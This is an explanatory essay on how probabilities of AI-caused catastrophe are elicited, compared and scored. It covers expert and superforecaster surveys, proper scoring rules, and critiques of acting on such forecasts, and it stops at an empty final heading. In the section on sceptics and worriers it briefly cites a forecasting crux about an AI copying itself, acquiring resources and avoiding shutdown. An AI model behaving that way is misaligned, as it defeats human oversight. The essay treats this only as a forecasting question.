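# Eliciting and scoring probabilities of rare catastrophes in AI forecasting

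## What a probability of catastrophe is and how forecasts are checked

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate, made by a person, a panel or a computer model, of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause deaths on an enormous scale before some date. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have produced such estimates for several years, and journalists often call them p(doom). Current estimates differ widely. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, and their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. On September 10 its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, showed 6% for the same outcome, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company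 Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is one person's estimate of the probability that everyone dies within ten years. The LEAP figure is the median of many forecasts of an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AIRO uses nearly the same threshold, at least 10% of the world's population, but its 6% is the median of forecasts from four AI models, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models make new forecasts every week, so the figure should be cited with its date.

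Even so, the figures can be compared in one direction. Anything that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity, and 2036 comes before 2050, so a person who puts extinction within a decade above 10% must also put the LEAP event above 10%. Hubinger's probability for the LEAP event must therefore be at least five times the median expert's, and the difference in wording cannot explain that gap. An expert's probability for the LEAP event only sets an upper limit on their probability of extinction, so an expert at 2% could put extinction anywhere from zero to 2%.

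The LEAP experts also answered under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
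|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, September 10, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100 the AI models are above the experts even in the rapid case.

The same LEAP experts gave a much higher probability to a less severe event. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, about thirty times their figure for the catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that another panel, of 272 experts, judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carry at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. This sounds far more alarming than anything in the table partly because the panel's threshold was lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could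 Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage on the scale of a civilisation. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the LEAP threshold.

When public figures give a probability of catastrophe, it is often unclear which event they mean. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is usually quoted as giving 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute presents this as his chance of human extinction within a few decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives it as the top of a 10% to 25% range for "a catastrophic outcome". Scribner adds that "doom"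 means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation, or loss of human control, to others. Probabilities can't be compared unless each one specifies a threshold, a cause and a deadline.

### Settling a forecast

In statistics, a forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. For a yes-or-no question, this is one number, the probability of yes. Resolving the question means settling it by what happened, using criteria the organisers wrote in advance. Strict criteria can give results that look odd. One LEAP question was whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered a stop to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because both models had already been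 released.

Judges would find it harder to decide whether AI caused a catastrophe than to establish the death toll, and LEAP's respondents disagree about what causation by AI would mean. Some wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. Because of this disagreement, two people could expect exactly the same events by 2050 and still answer the question differently.

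Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) prompts AI models to look first for comparable past events and their frequency. No AI system has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster of that event has to use the base rate of a wider class, such as pandemics, world wars or new technologies, and the answer depends heavily on which class they choose.

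Forecasting skill has two separate parts, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that one in ten of the events they give 10% happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and no discrimination. A second forecaster says 50% on 50 of the days, 25 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, five of which are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are much more useful for planning outdoor activities because they separate the days when rain is more likely from the rest. Some papers call discrimination "resolution", which can be confused with the settling of a question.

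*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) repeats a warning that, when most questions have a low prior probability, answering with the base rate gives better calibration than trying to forecast each one. Good calibration on a set of unlikely events is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into one number. Write *p* for the probability of yes, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are these, and for both a lower score is better:

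Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to rain tomorrow. If it rains, her Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and her log score is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. If it stays dry, her scores are 0.7² = 0.49 and −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The worst possible Brier score is 1. The log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score.

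What makes these two rules respectable is that neither can be gamed. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let *q* be what the forecaster believes and *p* what she reports. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

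The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.25. Her expected log score is also lower when she is honest, at 0.611 compared with 0.765 for the exaggeration.

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 to solve this problem, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general principle in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) cover this history and the general theory in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They also point out that, although no forecast can score better than the true probability in the long run under a proper rule, two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. This matters for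 catastrophe forecasts because presumably all of them are imperfect.

Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%, is not strictly proper. It is useless for rare events because 49%, 2% and one in a million all count as the same forecast of "no".

Propriety also assumes that judges resolve questions correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that it fails when resolutions are wrong or ambiguous, and the resulting distortion can be large for low probabilities. If judges resolve 1% of questions incorrectly, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance should expect a "yes" resolution about 1.1% of the time. Her best report is therefore 1.1%, eleven times what she believes. With the same error rate, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% should still report 50%.

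A forecaster can also have an excellent average Brier score with no idea which catastrophes will happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a hundred questions, half of them coin-flips and half of them events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flips, and her average score is 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events, but has enough skill on the coin-flips to cut his score there from 0.25 to 0.15. His average is better, at about 0.1. The rare questions contribute so little to the total that modest skill on the coin-flips outweighs perfect foresight on the rare events.

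### Two difficulties with very small probabilities

The first difficulty is that few people have any practice with probabilities below 1%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. The second number is 6,000 times smaller. For an event that would kill 800 million people, a 2% probability means 16 million expected deaths, while one in 300,000 means about 2,700.

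Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he retold it, she told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. She may have meant that figure literally, but she more likely meant "low", and outsiders can't tell which. Karger said that there was little or no research on whether people forecast accurately in this range, and that his institute did not know how to elicit such forecasts.

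The second difficulty is that almost no question about catastrophe has ever resolved yes. Karger gave the example of a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. In all likelihood none of them happens, so if one forecaster said 1% and another said one in a million, nobody learns who was right. The headline figures have the same problem. If 2050 passes without a catastrophe, the 2% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 6% forecast 0.0036. Both are very good scores, and they will arrive 24 years too late to help with any decision made now. As of November 2026, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) still described forecasting tournaments as unable to assess accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks.

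People who know about these problems have drawn three different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks researchers should keep asking for probabilities, both from experts and from people with a record of accurate forecasts. Karger argues that policy debates rest on somebody's probabilities anyway, so it is better to have them in the open. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy and that governments should not use them. Hinton does not clearly support either position, since he gives a figure of 10% to 20% but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "making a wild guess". The third position comes from hydrologists, seismologists and insurers, who regularly have to estimate the probability of a flood, an earthquake or a loss larger than any in their records. They calculate it from the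 many smaller events they have recorded.

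## The case for asking skilled forecasters

Policymakers already act on probabilities of catastrophe, though they rarely state them. When a legislature holds a hearing on AI, or a government divides a research budget between pandemics and asteroids, it assumes that the risks are large enough to deserve attention. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger argued that these assumptions are forecasts, and that people struggle to debate them until someone writes them down. Even a wrong figure helps, because readers can then say that they are much less worried than the panel, or that the panel has missed something important.

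Karger wants a record of forecasts of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, like the one economists have for the economy. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected regular predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and researchers at the Federal Reserve, where Karger also works, track how they change. The comparison is limited because inflation forecasts can soon be checked against the actual rate.

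Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) made the full argument for asking skilled forecasters in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They defend probability estimates against the idea, which they link to *The Black Swan* author Nassim Taleb, that governments should make institutions robust against extreme shocks instead of trying to estimate how likely those shocks are. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, answers that robustness is extremely expensive. No government can protect itself against everything, so it has to choose, and the choice implies a view about which shocks are more likely. This is a good argument that we can't set priorities without probabilities, but it leaves open whether a forecaster's explicit number is any better than a minister's unspoken one.

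Stated probabilities also let policymakers compare options. Karger and his co-authors measure a policy by the probability of the catastrophe without it minus the probability with it. Halving a risk of one in 1,000 lowers it by one in 2,000, while halving a risk of one in 100,000 lowers it by only one in 200,000. Both policies cut their risk by 50%, but the first is worth a hundred times as much if the two disasters are equally bad.

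Karger and colleagues want forecasters to report what they believe, under a proper scoring rule, and policymakers to allow for the stakes afterwards. They disagree with scholars who want forecasters to lean towards high numbers because underestimating a threat of extinction is a far worse mistake than overestimating it. If officials ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should explain why a 0.4% risk matters and leave the forecast unchanged.

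### How far skill reaches

Some people are also measurably better at forecasting than others. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's own account of LEAP, most superforecasters earned the title in earlier tournaments, and others through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open. They forecast things like the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the best forecasters kept performing well over several years. If their records had been luck, they would have fallen back to average the next year.

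These were short-range questions, however, and Karger says most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The 2022 authors also expect accuracy to fall towards chance as the date moves further away. They propose a rough formula:

accuracy at *t* years = short-range accuracy × d^√t

The constant *d* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means faster decay. With *d* = 0.75, a forecast for ten years ahead keeps 40% of its short-range accuracy, and one for 50 years ahead keeps 13%. A warning is useless if it comes too late to act on, so they multiply accuracy by a second quantity that grows with the time available. With *d* = 0.75, the product is highest for forecasts 5 to 10 years ahead. With *d* = 0.9, which they hope better incentives could achieve, it is highest at 20 to 40 years. All of this is guesswork, as they say themselves,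 but on the same formula a 2022 forecast for 2100 would keep between 8% (*d* = 0.75) and 39% (*d* = 0.9) of its short-range accuracy.

They think the most useful forecasters will be people who revise their views often in small steps, and that society should treat survival as a series of five-to-ten-year problems, so their case doesn't depend on anyone being able to forecast as far ahead as 2100. They cite simulations by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, who found that policymakers can often replace long-range forecasts with short-range ones with acceptable losses, as long as they can still change course when new data arrive.

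Short forecasts only help if they have some bearing on the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues propose to find the relevant ones with conditional trees, in which forecasters estimate a distant event twice, once assuming that some nearer event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. They rate each nearer event A by an "evidence ratio" for the later event X:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average spread of the forecasts within each branch)

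Here ε is a small constant, and the spread is a standard deviation. In their made-up example, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. The forecasters give X a 45% chance if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the spread were 10 percentage points in each branch, the ratio would be about 3.5. If A were instead the Red Sox winning the World Series, the forecasters would give X 15% either way, so the ratio would be zero. The method works only if some event in the next few years would change people's minds about the distant one, and researchers could test whether such events exist.

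### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran its first large test of these ideas, the XPT, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Before the XPT, people who wanted probabilities of rare catastrophes mostly relied on individual estimates, especially those in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction.

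The participants worked in four stages. First they made forecasts alone. Then they joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with some of 45 shorter-range questions.

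The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, the organisers rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting other participants' answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. They also paid for written explanations that persuaded others. Karger sees such explanations as an answer to the complaint that officials don't use forecasts. He accepts that US intelligence agencies did not include crowd forecasts in their reports even after tournaments had shown them to be accurate, and he thinks one reason is that decision-makers want to know the reasoning behind a number.

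These were the median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe has the same meaning as in LEAP.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

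The last row, Karger's favourite, covers asteroids, solar flares and other dangers outside human control. The two groups practically agreed on these, which is evidence against his earlier suspicion that experts might simply be worse at small probabilities and exaggerate all of them. They probably agreed because the geological record of asteroid impacts gives everyone the same base rate. On AI, where no such record exists, the experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

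The two groups differed much less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

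Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and could do so because a wrong forecast might not embarrass them until far in the future. The participants most worried about AI fit this explanation, since their long-range forecasts were especially extreme but their short-range ones were not.

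Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details. Most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. If his experience was typical, the XPT was a poor test of whether debate can bring people's views closer together.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

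The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, and 11 domain experts who were seriously concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the concerned experts, as did members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

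The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't listened to each other or had put in too little effort. The institute found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger asks critics who still blame poor engagement whether 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, and says he knows of no evidence that it would.

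The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. This was the hopeful explanation because, if it was correct, events by 2030 would show who was right, as in a good conditional tree. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, one of the top cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

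The sceptics' answers to the METR question show why the effect is so small. They gave such a finding a 1% chance, and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Their current 0.1% must equal the average of their probabilities with and without the finding, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Their probability without the finding is therefore about 0.09%, so they see a 99% chance that the question will teach them almost nothing. For this dispute, the 2022 plan to use near-term questions to inform distant ones largely failed.

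The institute found more support for the other two explanations, different expectations about the long run and different views of how the world works. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

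The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. I think this is the best evidence for the institute's approach, because someone comparing 0.12% with 20% would not have expected the two groups to be so close. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

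### Who took part

The most serious objection to the XPT concerns its experts. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The recruitment notice asked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that people who choose to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone.

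The organisers concede part of this objection, warning in their report that those who signed up don't represent the experts in each field. The 12% and 3% in the table are therefore not the views of AI researchers in general. The agreement about natural causes is some evidence against the objection, since a group selected for pessimism should have been pessimistic about asteroids too. But participants who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological risks, which suggests that general pessimism played a part.

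The objection weakens the superforecasters' figures much less. Someone who ignored the experts entirely would still have the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.13% chance, or about one in 47, of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters may have biases of their own, and they did no better than the experts on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

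### Asking the same people again

LEAP, which the institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years, draws on a wider group, including leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists spend much less time on each survey than the XPT required, with a median of 44 minutes in the first three waves.

In the ninth survey wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe, first from any cause and then directly because of AI, with deaths measured against the population at the start of the five-year period. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe was about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress by 2030 (1% versus 0.08%), and five times higher by 2050 (5% versus 1%). Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed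 the increase to society having less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The experts' median forecast for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming rapid progress. The wider recruitment may explain much of the difference, though the shorter surveys and the passage of four years could also matter. AI had not come to seem less important in the meantime. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, both experts and superforecasters had raised their forecasts within nine months. Karger hoped to record revisions like this, which are visible only when a question is repeated.

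The ninth wave also compared AI with other dangers. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

Superforecasters gave the smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, a 70% chance of happening by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event does happen, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance it comes by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so this forecast, unlike the one for the catastrophe, could be checked against an outcome within a decade.

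## The case against using these probabilities

Few people object to forecasts that can be checked within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, approve of forecasting how AI will change jobs or how much militaries will spend on it. They also accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as something a company might use for its own decisions, but they object to governments acting on them.

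The objection rests on the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them to anyone. But if a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%, it has to explain that number to the companies and to everyone who would have used the models, and only the forecaster can supply the explanation.

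### Where a number could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster cannot persuade a sceptic to accept a probability of human extinction from AI by using past frequencies, a model of how the world works, or her own judgment.

To estimate a probability from past frequencies, a forecaster must choose a reference class, the wider class of events that supplies the base rate. Insurers price car cover from accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might shift the result by 20%, which they can tolerate. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a forecaster in 2015 could have classed a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents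 with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge the main unknowns, which are whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether people would lose control of it. The 2023 experiment with sceptics and worriers supports their argument, since the two groups started from different classes of past events and continued to disagree widely.

A good model can substitute for past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. This works because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power that a human-level system would need. It assumes that such a system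 needs about as much as a human brain, and it also assumes a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the estimate would not help predict whether people would lose control of the system.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the spread of forecasts in the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' 75th percentile was 1%, and their 25th was too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. An expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th therefore differed at least a hundredfold, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written explanations and found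 speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

### Why a good record doesn't settle it

A forecaster with no model and no reference class can still ask people to trust her forecast because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then says, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection with aliens.

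A forecaster's track record also can't reveal the error that matters most here, which is overstating tiny risks. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never goes below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to show with the log score that he is worse than a forecaster who always gives the true probability. Underestimates are different, because the log score gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on an event that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should choose the higher end of her range.

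The argument that the log score inflates forecasts of rare risks is weak. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Her best report under the log score is the average, 0.37%, which is nearly four times the middle value. But 0.37% is also the correct probability given her beliefs, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

Critics' better argument that these probabilities are inflated concerns who makes the forecasts. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about extinction. Averaging the forecasts won't remove a shared bias about extinction, and nothing will expose it the way a few elections would expose a bias towards incumbents among election forecasters.

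Narayanan and Kapoor admit there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for legislators, but it doesn't change how large the risk is.

### Acting without the number

Critics worry most about officials multiplying these probabilities by the harm a catastrophe would cause. If a catastrophe would kill billions, even a 1% chance means an enormous expected loss, and almost any precaution seems justified. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might ever be born, it outweighs all other concerns at any probability above zero. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational however unlikely God is, because the possible reward is infinite.

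The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a mild example of the problem in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The multiplication is correct, but with a reduction a thousand times smaller the expected number would be about eight thousand, and nobody has a way to tell which reduction is more realistic. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he should be.

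Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reader thought that policies should also have to do good if the risk turns out to be high.

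Since then, Kapoor and Narayanan have put less weight on the quality of forecasts and more on the kind of policy. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as a transformative technology like electricity rather than something close to a separate species. In May 2026 they argued that a government needs especially strong reasons to intervene when it acts on harms that haven't yet happened, restricts people who wouldn't be responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They also doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear non-proliferation has been somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas rivals can match the most advanced AI within months. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that attacks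 do less damage.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) repeat that resilience must become central. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as one defence among many. Their position depends much less on whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%, but it still depends on a forecast that resilience will work better than restriction.

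### When the harm has no fixed size

Even a forecaster who got the probability exactly right could mislead people, according to Nassim Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. A yes-or-no forecast gives the chance that a loss will pass some threshold. The people exposed to the loss need to know how far past the threshold it could go. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from events beyond a threshold K into two parts:

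expected loss beyond K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, integrated from K to infinity

P(x) is the probability of a loss larger than x. The expected loss from events beyond a threshold K has two parts. The first, K × P(K), is what the expected loss would be if every such event caused a loss of exactly K. The second is the expected loss in excess of K, which a yes-or-no forecast of whether the loss will exceed K leaves out.

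Suppose an insurer faces two hazards, each with a 1% chance of costing more than $1 billion. When hazard A passes that threshold, it costs $1.1 billion on average. Hazard B follows the pattern behind the "80/20 rule", the observation that a fifth of Italians owned four-fifths of the land. Taleb calculates that under this pattern, the average loss beyond any high threshold is more than seven times the threshold, which would be more than $7 billion here.

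| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Average loss when that happens | $1.1 billion | $7.25 billion |
| First part of the formula | $10 million | $10 million |
| Second part of the formula | $1 million | $62.5 million |
| Expected loss beyond the threshold | $11 million | $72.5 million |

A forecaster can be correct in giving two hazards, A and B, a 1% probability each when B would cause much larger losses, but an insurer who charges the same premium for both will lose a lot of money on B.

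Tracking only the probability of a large loss can make a danger seem to shrink, because the expected loss from such events can rise as their probability falls. Taleb shows this with the lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. If the average loss stays fixed and the spread parameter rises from 0.5 to 2, the chance of an above-average loss falls from 40% to 16%, while the share of the total expected loss that comes from such events rises from 60% to 84%.

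Taleb's examples from finance have the same structure. In one, a fund's daily result is 1 − x², where x is the size of that day's price move, so the fund gains when the price moves by less than one unit and can lose heavily when it moves by more. The manager predicts that the average daily move over a week will be below one. In a week with five moves of one unit and two days with no movement, the fund makes 2. In a week with six quiet days and one move of five units, it loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is correct both times.

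Taleb also thinks forecasters' track records are less meaningful than they appear. Brier scores always lie between 0 and 1, so an average over many questions stabilizes quickly, even when one event could do more damage than all the others together. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) applied this reasoning to Covid-19, because infections multiply and the largest pandemics are far larger than typical ones.

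How much Taleb's objection matters for AI depends on the threshold. About eight billion people are alive, and LEAP's catastrophe kills at least 800 million of them, so two people who agree on its probability can disagree about the expected deaths by a factor of ten at most. The XPT's probabilities of extinction varied far more than that. Extinction has a fixed size if only people now alive count, so a yes-or-no question describes it well. The objection is much more damaging to LEAP's question about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event could be anything from a plane crash to the end of humanity, so the experts' 62% is a very poor guide to the expected harm.

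### Whether precaution needs probabilities

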